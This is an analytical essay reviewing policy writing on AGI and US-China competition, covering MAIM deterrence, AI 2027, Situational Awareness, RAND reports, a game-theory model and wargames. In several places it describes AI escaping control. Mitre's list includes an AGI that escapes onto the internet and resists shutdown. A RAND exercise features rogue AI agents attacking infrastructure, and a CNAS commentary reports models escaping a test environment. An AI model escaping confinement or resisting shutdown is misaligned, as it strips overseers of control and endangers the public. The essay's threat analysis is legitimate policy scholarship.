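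Hendrycks and Khoja prefer fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", as the threshold. They say AGI would be a "vacuous" one. Abecassis objected that a recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds. They also think thresholds need not be exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. This comparison is weaker than they suppose, because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, but a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually, and outsiders might not know when humans had stopped making any of the decisions.

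The two sides disagree about the facts that determine whether the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND's AGI newsletter, Mazarr restates the March objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe how vulnerable the industry is but do not address that number, and Delaney notes that computing power is very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. Both positions depend on how many sites an attacker would have to disable to set a national program back by six months, and a referee might have insisted on an estimate.

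The exchange did change one claim. The original paper described a standoff in which, as Mazarr quotes it, "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state which stopped its program in response to a threat would lose the program, much as if it had been attacked, so it might as well carry on. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja still expect deterrence to work in practice, but they also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a state raced on, because escalating sabotage would slow it down, push it toward safer methods and reveal its intentions. This weaker claim is easier to defend. They have a better answer to the complaint that victims could not tell who had attacked them, because although a state must identify its attacker to retaliate, it can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

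Delaney, one of the critics, later restated the theory more clearly than its authors had. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead. MAIM then requires that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China responds with attacks that delay the American program by at least six months, and that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He puts these at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplies them to get about 25 percent. The figures are personal guesses, but readers can see which ones they disagree with. Someone who thought China was certain to expect this loss of power, and accepted the other two figures, would get 36 percent.

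By 2026 two of the three RAND critics had proposed alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience in their Rideout strategy. This advice is nearly the opposite of MAIM's, because MAIM depends on sabotage, which hardening makes more difficult. Which advice is better depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could take control. In that case a well-protected data center is reassuring. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion could carry one state far ahead of the rest, the same protection would look like a way for that state to finish building superintelligence undisturbed.

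This debate served much of the purpose of peer review. The RAND specialists published objections in about a week, far sooner than a journal's referees would have reported, and readers could see who the critics were and what they thought.

No one had the authority to settle a disputed point. No editor could require Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to estimate the number of targets or to put the weaker version of their claim in the paper. Hendrycks and Khoja chose which objections to answer. Their reply appeared in AI Frontiers, which invites critiques from readers, but Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief and the center he directs funds it, as a note below the essay discloses. People who read only the original paper also miss any criticism published later.

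Both the paper and the RAND commentary later reappeared in the journal *Superintelligence - Robotics - Safety and Alignment*. This does not show that either passed peer review, because authors can opt out of it by ticking a box on the journal's Submissions page. The journal sets no length limit and allows up to 30 percent of a text to be AI-generated without human changes. Someone who counts every article published in a "journal" could mistake these reprints for evidence that MAIM has entered refereed scholarship.

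### Scenarios, insiders and second thoughts

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues posted in April 2025, is even less like an academic article. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model early in 2027, and its AI systems take over its research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity loses control, and one in which the company slows down.

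A scenario forces its authors to be specific. They had to decide when the theft happens and how the White House reacts, so a reader can point to any month that seems implausible. But a vivid sequence can seem more probable than it is. If ten events each had a 90 percent chance given the ones before, the whole story would have only about a 35 percent chance of coming true.

Self-publication also made revision easy. In December 2025 the same group released a new forecasting model and pushed back its April estimate for the full automation of coding by some years. The original story stayed online with its dates, so readers could compare the two. Journals publish corrections and follow-up articles, but few authors can use them to revise a forecast within eight months and explain the new calculation at whatever length they like.

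Aschenbrenner used the freedom of self-publishing differently, by writing as an insider. He had worked at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He reports San Francisco rumors about chip orders, and an intern's account of a senior researcher who could predict the results of experiments without running them. Such material is useful when laboratories no longer publish their methods, and a university scholar might never have heard it, but it is nearly impossible to check. Journal editors would have cut these passages or asked for documents he could not supply.

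They would probably have cut the prescriptions as well. He wants the government to lock down the laboratories and keep the largest computing clusters in the United States, and he says the companies have a duty to work with the military. These demands gave officials something to accept or reject, whatever they thought of the trend lines.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Forecasts with dates are useful because they can be proven wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains fewer testable claims than the other two documents, because its main prediction, that states will disable threatening projects, is conditional and has no date.

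| Forecast | Due | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: models match PhDs on a hard science test | Within a generation or two | Happened in September 2024 |
| *Situational Awareness*: key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | June 2025 to June 2026 | Not publicly known |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Open, with AI doing a growing share |
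| *Situational Awareness*: US government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| *Situational Awareness*: algorithms improve ten times as fast | 2028 | Open |
| *Situational Awareness*: superintelligence | End of the decade | Open |
| *AI 2027*: AI outperforms the best human programmers | March 2027 | Open |

The science test was GPQA, a set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In June 2024 the best model scored about 60 percent on it, and specialists with doctorates scored about 80. Three months later OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten such specialists on the hardest part of the test. The method also supports Aschenbrenner, who had suggested that a little extra training might teach models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1. But he could not put this kind of unhobbling on his graph, so o1's success supports his general sense of where the field was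 going more than his calculation of effective compute.

The leak he feared is hard to score as a forecast. Axios listed among his main predictions that the United States would lose key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones, which is equally consistent with successful theft and with capable Chinese engineers working from published research. The public doesn't know which explanation is correct, though intelligence agencies may.

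The broadest assessment of Aschenbrenner's forecasts is Dubach (2026), *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, published on a personal blog. Dubach found that, by 21 May 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, had gained support or were on track. But political events had differed from the forecasts. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so the political forecasts may still come true.

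These misses matter for the security argument because Aschenbrenner expected the technology to change the politics. He thought that as AI improved and its revenues grew, the American and Chinese governments would recognize what was at stake. MAIM depends on the same recognition, since a state would sabotage a rival's project only if the project frightened it. The technology has largely advanced on the schedule he predicted, and by late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Yet Mazarr finds that neither government seems to see the stakes this way so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

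## Reports from RAND and other think tanks

RAND began working on AGI before either government showed much alarm. In December 2023, six months before *Situational Awareness*, it launched an initiative to ask how the US government should respond if AGI emerged. RAND's technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers had only to accept AGI as "a technically credible possibility", without agreeing on when it might emerge. That claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's and too weak to support one detailed plan, so the initiative's researchers have mostly mapped out dangers and rehearsed responses.

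### Five problems and their remedies

Mitre and Predd set out five dangers in February 2025, and Mitre presented them to the Senate a month later. The first is a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyber capability that exploits holes in an enemy's defenses so well that the enemy could not retaliate in kind after one strike. The second is a systemic shift in power, which would not depend on a single weapon. AGI might change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should keep decisions at headquarters or delegate them. The armed forces that adapted best would gain, even if another country had built AGI first.

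The third danger is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" and talk nonexperts through making a weapon of mass destruction or destructive malware. Mitre grants that building such a weapon takes more than knowing how, but he says that progress in related fields is making the practical work easier and that AI agents could do some of it. The fourth is that an AGI could become an independent actor, escaping onto the internet and resisting attempts to turn it off because it could not pursue its goal while off. The fifth is instability, in which governments arm or attack because of what they believe about a rival's progress.

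Mitre suggested that the senators use the list to judge how well the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. The list works better as a checklist than as a forecast, because he doesn't rank the problems or say how likely they are.

In a talk that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, as his own advice to the government shows. In a video published with the testimony, he calls it critical to look for paths to a wonder weapon, and he wants military operators to experiment with advanced AI. These steps would make a rival less likely to get the weapon first or adapt faster. But a rival that noticed the search would have more reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough, and running a powerful model on more networks would create more places from which it could be stolen or escape. Locking the best models inside a few guarded laboratories would make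 them harder for terrorists to reach, but also harder for the soldiers and companies who were supposed to adopt them.

### Eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) examine how AGI might affect the standing of the United States and its rivals. They first searched Google Scholar for academic publications on the subject, but found it "highly undertheorized". They therefore added statements by companies, journalists and technologists, including detailed scenarios that Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo had self-published.

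The scenarios were drafted, tested in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, and then revised. The resulting eight futures are sorted by who gains and how centralized AGI development is.

| Who gains | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
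| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The researchers chose centralization as a dimension partly because the interviewees kept raising it and partly because Washington can influence it. If AGI needs enormous computing power, few actors can build it, and export controls on chips may reduce the number further. The number would grow if a breakthrough made training cheap, or if a model's owners released it, because a finished model is software that anyone can copy. The researchers acknowledge that the two dimensions are not independent, since cheap training would both spread AGI and weaken the controls that might have kept the United States in the lead.

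They then look for the assumptions behind each future, using a RAND technique called assumption-based planning. A planner lists what must be true for a plan to work, finds the assumptions most likely to fail, and chooses "signposts" that would give early warning. In the first scenario, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, yet the United States and its allies come out ahead. This scenario assumes that defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, and that American firms adopt the technology fast enough for the profits to pay for further development. It also assumes that allies help keep chips from China and Russia, because the United States does not control the supply chain alone. The last assumption is that a lead in technology turns into a lead in power. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is true, because a country that followed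 closely behind might get most of the benefits. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead depends on the same assumption, but he is much more confident in it.

The researchers chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". But because the table shows all eight futures in boxes of equal size, readers can end up taking them equally seriously, though one may be a hundred times as likely as another.

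The table also has gaps. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world, so in their last row development stops because governments choose to stop it or go to war, not because AGI proves too hard to build. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes that case, a "Plateau" in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. The RAND table also has no separate row for a future in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense. The researchers fold it into the first two rows because one side usually gains more. But Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, which makes this outcome at least as plausible as several that the table lists separately.

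### When racing pays

In 1950, two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays the other than if both do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when a race between two countries has this structure.

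In their model, one of two countries builds AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff *B* for using the technology later. Each country either holds back or races, which means moving resources from safety to speed. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the country that holds back wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country races, both lose *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. These assumptions give each country the following expected payoffs.

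| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Race | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Racing against a rival that holds back improves a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. Racing is therefore the better choice when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, whatever the rival does. If *c* is larger, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and they face a coordination game.

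Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a country that holds back against a racer has a one-in-four chance of winning. The extra chance of winning is then worth 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives the payoffs for a cost below 20 and for a cost above 20.

| Choices | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races | 70 for the racer, 30 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |
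| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

At a cost of 10, both countries race and each ends up with 50 instead of 60. At a cost of 30, a country that raced alone would end up 10 worse off, so an agreement to hold back could last. But a country that expects the other to race should race too, because it would get 30 instead of 10. This is true however high the cost, since the first country to race has already triggered all of it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favoring acceleration until governments design ways to coordinate. That follows from the model if both countries are already racing.

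But the result depends on a second racer adding nothing to the danger, which is hard to accept when the cost includes instability between great powers. Two countries cutting corners on safety are presumably also more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more than 20 to the cost, a country whose rival was racing would do best to hold back. Abraham and colleagues, whose reviewers included an economist at Northwestern University, list this among eleven assumptions that could change the result. Another is that both governments judge the danger to be the same. If China put the cost at 10 and the United States put it at 30, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would do best to race too.

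The researchers also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a fixed chance in each round that AGI arrives and the game ends. If each country holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for good, cheating gives a head start of only one round. With a cost of 10, and if the countries' choices don't affect what they gain from ordinary AI progress in the meantime, cheating is worthwhile only when AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving in that round. A round is in effect the time it takes to catch a cheater. An agreement could survive if that took a month, but probably not if it took three years and AGI was two years away. The critics of MAIM doubted that governments could track each other's progress at all, and that doubt applies here too.

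Abraham and colleagues do not estimate the quantities in the model, and nobody has measured them, so the model cannot show whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the label for nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI. In RAND's later series of games, Root includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could make cooperation possible. The algebra is most useful for identifying where people disagree. Someone who thinks Washington should race can use it to specify whether this is because the prize is large, because the danger is small, or because China will race anyway.

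### A crisis in two hours

RAND runs its "Day After AGI" exercises because its researchers think nobody yet knows which factors matter, and building a model requires knowing them. The researchers also expect US policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, and they think officials can prepare for a crisis even if they cannot predict it.

Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Smith and colleagues report on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and power and water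 systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
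| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government cannot mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first days could rule out the right response later.

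The scenario hid the attacker's identity, so players were bound to ask for better ways to identify attackers, and that request on its own is weak evidence. The conflict between the responses is more informative because the players had to discover it themselves. It also came up in all four runs, even though most players in the first three were analysts and all the players in the fourth were current or former officials.

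The players also wanted ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, backups for finance, food and health care, and communications that a rogue AI could not compromise. Some players would have asked civilians to destroy dangerous robots, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Ideas for attacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

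Players in every run said the United States would need China's help against a rogue AI, and they suggested setting up a back channel in advance. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Smith and colleagues found that American officials and analysts would probably ask for Beijing's help, but because nobody in the exercises played China, they could not test whether Beijing would give it or believe that a rogue AI was to blame.

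### A Cold War precedent

Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They look for remedies in the developments that made the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers more stable.

The name of their strategy, AGI Rideout, recalls the best known of these. In the 1950s, American bombers sat on a few airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed most of them. Albert Wohlstetter, then at RAND, warned in Foreign Affairs in 1959 that this made deterrence far less secure than people assumed. Missiles in hardened silos and on submarines later allowed each side to ride out an attack and still retaliate, so neither had to fire first in a crisis to avoid losing its weapons.

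Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be similarly resilient, so that an attack would achieve too little to be worth the risk. They also want the United States to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. They intend the strategy to prevent a disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

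In terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, Rideout makes losing the race less harmful. If good defenses raised the value of coming second from 20 to 70, the extra chance of winning would be worth only 0.25 × 30, or 7.5. That is less than a cost of 10, so each country would prefer to hold back if the other did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Washington could bring about part of this change on its own.

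The analogy is weaker on defense against new weapons. A submarine that survived an attack could destroy cities with its existing warheads, whatever the enemy had since invented, but a surviving data center helps only if its research program can produce defenses in time. If a rival's AGI found a cyber weapon of the kind Mitre describes, a resilient industry might survive the first attack and still be too far behind to prevent a second. Rideout, like Mazarr's advice to harden and disperse, therefore works best if AI advances in steps that a well-prepared country can match.

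### Assuming that AGI arrives

These reports all reason about AGI, which does not exist. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes is unusually open about this. He "stipulates" a world where AGI exists or is imminent and reasons about what would follow, but declines to judge whether or when it will emerge. He calls his method "informed speculation" and bases it on the history of US-China rivalry, international relations and global security.

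Stipulation lets specialists on China or war contribute without first settling an argument about computer science, and ask questions for which there are no data. Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the information people receive, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. He then examines the choices each government would face in four phases, when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both have it. He recommends, among other things, that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. An analyst who started from current trends, with American companies ahead, might not have considered that case.

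Stokes's conclusions depend on how closely AGI resembles the kind he assumes. The phase in which only one country has AGI matters a great deal if it lasts for years, but hardly matters if spies can copy the system in a few weeks. A system that could do everything a human expert can, but at ten times the cost, might change economic growth very little and still be worth paying for to design weapons. Stokes allows for some of this by discussing the limits of each mechanism and accepting that the phases might blur together.

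The reports also define AGI differently. Stokes's AGI matches people at many tasks, while Pavel and colleagues assume one that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change that brings materially different payoffs from those of existing AI. Their model therefore assumes that AGI will be a sharp break with large consequences, and cannot be evidence that it will be. A reader who takes the value of reaching AGI first from one report and the length of the lead from another may base a strategy on a system that neither report describes.

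In one part of *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes asks how far China is pursuing AGI now, and finds a messy mixture of approaches. Beijing is giving AGI a higher priority than before, but China's AI community does not organize itself around the goal as Silicon Valley does, and might never do so. Other researchers can check this finding against Chinese policies and spending, and it would be useful even if nobody ever built AGI. It also matters for the game model, in which both countries want to be first. If China mainly wants to put existing AI to use, American efforts to be first may be causing much of the danger.

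### An objection, and the case for planning anyway

Some think-tank writing rejects AGI as a basis for policy. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an opinion article that CNAS also posted on its website, praises the White House for leaving AGI out of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It argues that the term is arbitrary and has no clear definition, and that policymakers should take an evidence-based approach to deploying and adopting AI. It also suggests that laboratories benefit from encouraging the belief that AGI is imminent, because anxious students and teachers then rush to use their products, which brings in more users, data and revenue.

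RAND argues that planning does not require a forecast. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay for the Foreign Affairs website, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that national security leaders rarely get to choose what they worry about. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world. Mitre and Predd made a similar argument when they launched RAND's newsletter, writing that if the government wrongly assumed AGI was not coming, it would be "intellectually bankrupt" on the day AGI arrived. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, urges governments to prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

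Contingency planning answers the complaint that nobody knows when AGI will come, but not the complaint that people disagree about what the word means. Officials cannot tell whether to activate a plan for AGI if they disagree about what AGI is. The Robot Insurgency exercise sensibly avoids this problem by describing what the machines do, so players don't have to decide whether they count as AGI. CNAS has since published a commentary on an incident OpenAI disclosed, which CNAS calls the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and gaining unauthorized internet access. Officials could have planned for such an escape without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

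Planning also takes time and money that the government could spend on adopting the AI it already has. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened experts and two members of Congress to discuss "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whether or not AGI arrives. The players in RAND's exercises identified several, such as hardening the networks that run critical infrastructure and military communications. These measures would also help against ordinary hackers.

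But the more expensive or dangerous a measure is, the more its value depends on how likely AGI is. In CNAS's report, Stokes recommends a scenario exercise for officials to work out when and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI. The exercise would take little time, so even a small chance of AGI is enough to justify it. An actual intervention could start a war between nuclear powers, so a president considering one would need to know how likely AGI was and how soon it might come.

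## Essays in Foreign Affairs

Foreign Affairs essays run to a few thousand words and usually end with recommendations to a government. In 2023, the magazine's essays on advanced AI mentioned AGI only in passing, if at all. By the summer of 2025, its contributors were debating whether Washington should race to develop it.

### Nuclear lessons and new institutions

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison reason from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed that a UN authority should own all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. But over the following decades the two rivals accepted narrower limits that suited them both, including a ban on testing in the atmosphere and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison conclude that calls to pause or abolish AI will fail as the 1946 plan did, because no great power has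 given up a technology that it feared a rival would use against it. They think limits on the most dangerous uses have a better chance. Superhuman AI is one of several possible dangers in the essay, alongside viruses made by small groups, and the argument does not depend on it.

*The Path to AI Arms Control*, by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, called for an American commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests before companies release new models. American and Chinese scientists would advise the two presidents, and eventually an agency would be set up like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Kissinger and Allison admit that AI is harder to inspect than warheads, which can be counted, because it advances in people's minds and in laboratories. But they do not explain what their agency would inspect. The Strategist's *AI, arms control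 and the new cold war* raised the political objection that Washington would be asking Beijing to help build a system of restraint while using export controls to hold back China in particular.

Two months earlier, in *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed monitoring advanced chips and data centers as a partial answer to the inspection problem. They also recognized that controlling hardware does little to stop a finished model from spreading, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

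Their second reason for thinking the nuclear comparison out of date was that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI can do and who may use it, so a treaty between governments would leave out the people in control. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to attend summits and sign agreements, with governments keeping a final veto. They proposed a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an arrangement between Washington and Beijing to prevent an arms race, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" with the power to take down extremely dangerous models posted online. AGI appears in the plan only as a strong reason for the two governments to cooperate, since an AGI that could copy itself and that nobody controlled would threaten both. Suleyman ran an AI company at the time, as the essay mentions, and his proposal would have given companies like his a formal role in writing the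 rules.

### Five races and a contingency

By 2025 the main subject was competition with China. *The Real AI Race*, by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, opens with members of the Trump administration promising American dominance. One of them, the AI adviser David Sacks, had cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Others used the same slogan to justify keeping such chips from China. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their summary for RAND's newsletter, Kahl and Mitre divide the contest into five races, only one of which is for AGI.

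| Race | American difficulty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Building the best models, and perhaps AGI | The best Chinese models are only months behind | Secure computing power, energy and talent; enforce export controls; protect laboratories from spies |
| Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Slow procurement, and no early access to new models | Develop applications jointly with AI companies |
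| Using AI across the economy | China leads in industrial robots | Subsidize AI in manufacturing and retrain workers |
| Supplying the world's AI infrastructure | Private investors neglect poorer countries, where China offers subsidized systems | Help finance infrastructure and offer access to American cloud computing |
| The race to the bottom on safety | Haste tempts both sides to cut corners | Rehearse crises, and share information on incidents and safety with China |

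Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the race for AGI and is much less secure in the other races. They doubt that reaching AGI first would be decisive, because advanced models are becoming easier to obtain and the country that used them best would gain the most. Their evidence is that China trails by only months, but Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might be enough to win. The disagreement is about how fast AI would improve once it did its own research. If that improvement took a decade, a few months would hardly matter, and Kahl and Mitre would be right to worry more about factories and procurement.

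Chorev and Predd, writing the same month, argue that the government could have to confront AGI this decade, if not during the current presidential term. They add Joe Biden to the examples of Bush and Obama. Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia so that he could concentrate on China, but Russia then invaded Ukraine. In each case officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the worst form they might take. Chorev and Predd offer little evidence that AGI is near, beyond the race between companies and the almost daily news of breakthroughs, and they say nobody can know the path AI will take. They advise the government to work through the hard choices in advance and to start now on practical steps that reduce the risks or make the country more competitive.

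The examples of the three presidents are good evidence that surprises happen, but don't help much in deciding which surprise to prepare for. Bush's advisers could have listed a dozen possible shocks in early 2001, and a serious plan for each would have taken time from the rest. The title, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, also goes further than the argument supports. A president who literally assumed the worst about a Chinese project might order a preventive attack, whereas Chorev and Predd recommend "humility and caution".

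### The case against chasing AGI

In September 2025 the magazine published *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the IR scholar whose book Mitre had cited to the Senate. They criticize the focus on AGI, arguing that the United States could keep producing the world's best models and still fall behind countries that make better use of them.

They give three reasons to doubt that a race to AGI is worth running. First, AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody knows what would count as winning. Second, the models of 2025 still reasoned shallowly, like those of 2022, and lacked long-term memory. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, looked like an ordinary improvement. Third, new technologies usually change the world slowly, as people adopt them. Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but carmakers around the world profited from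 it, and Ford came to dominate the early market because of how it built cars rather than its engines.

The complaint about shallow reasoning is weaker now that models have become much better at mathematics and programming. The historical argument has held up better, but it compares AI to engines, which could not design their successors. Believers and skeptics disagree about whether AI will be able to design its own, so the comparison will mainly persuade readers who already doubt that it will.

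The essay also gives little evidence for the cost in its title. Horowitz and Kahn quote a senator who called AGI "here and now", and mention a bill to set up an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon and a congressional commission's call for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. These examples show that politicians were talking about AGI, but not that this diverted money or attention from anything else. They acknowledge that the White House's AI Action Plan may not mention AGI, and that spending on research, chips and electricity would serve both aims.

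Horowitz and Kahn's advice holds up better, because most of it would be worth following even if AGI were close. They want the government to train public employees to use AI, replace outdated data systems, spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon, and give university researchers access to computing power. They treat China as a partial model because, although Beijing also invests in AGI, its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use of AI across industries by 2027. Stokes came to a similar view of Chinese priorities a year later. Horowitz and Kahn do not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI, so their advice is compatible with the contingency plans that Chorev and Predd had called for two months earlier.

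### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman wrote in January 2026 that confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions, which they reduced to three questions. One is whether progress will lead to superintelligence, which they expect could improve itself, or will remain "bounded and jagged". Bounded progress slows at some point, at least for a while, and jagged progress is uneven, so a system might be superb at programming and poor at judgment.

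They also ask how easily a rival could copy a breakthrough. It might steal a model or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. But copying would be hard if the best systems also required special hardware, unusual data and experienced staff. The last question is whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or concentrating on using and imitating what others invent. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which makes eight combinations.

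| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilize to get there first, tighten export controls, explore mutual restraint |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Secure the lead, slow down for safety, give allies access |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep pace, and strengthen defenses against cyber and biological attack |
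| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses and safeguards, or consider holding back |
| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and industry, adopt AI quickly, spread American systems |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity, and offer partners safe systems |
| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems as fast as possible, partly by opening or licensing them |
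| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

China is racing in both World One and World Seven, so any difference in policy between them comes from the technology. In World One, superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and the first country to build it might keep its lead for good. Sullivan and Feldman would consider a second Manhattan Project, perhaps using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Washington would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect models, training data and data centers against theft and sabotage. It might also seek an agreement with Beijing to limit development while safety research caught up, though Sullivan and Feldman expect this to be fragile. If the United States built superintelligence first, it would have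 to decide whether to stop other countries from building it too.

In World Seven, AI levels off and copying is easy, so secrecy achieves little. The United States might publish safe versions of its key systems, or license them widely, so that other countries run them on American or allied platforms. Export controls would help less and could in extreme cases do harm. Washington would also invest much more public money in data centers and networks abroad, through bodies such as the Development Finance Corporation, the government's overseas investment agency.

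Mistaking either of these worlds for the other would do harm, but mistaking World One for World Seven would be harder to undo. A government that published its best models because it believed it was in World Seven could not take them back if superintelligence turned out to be close. One that mobilized for World One by mistake would waste money and lose foreign markets, which its successors could try to recover. Sullivan and Feldman ask planners to check which policies they could reverse, and by that test open release looks riskier than a large research budget.

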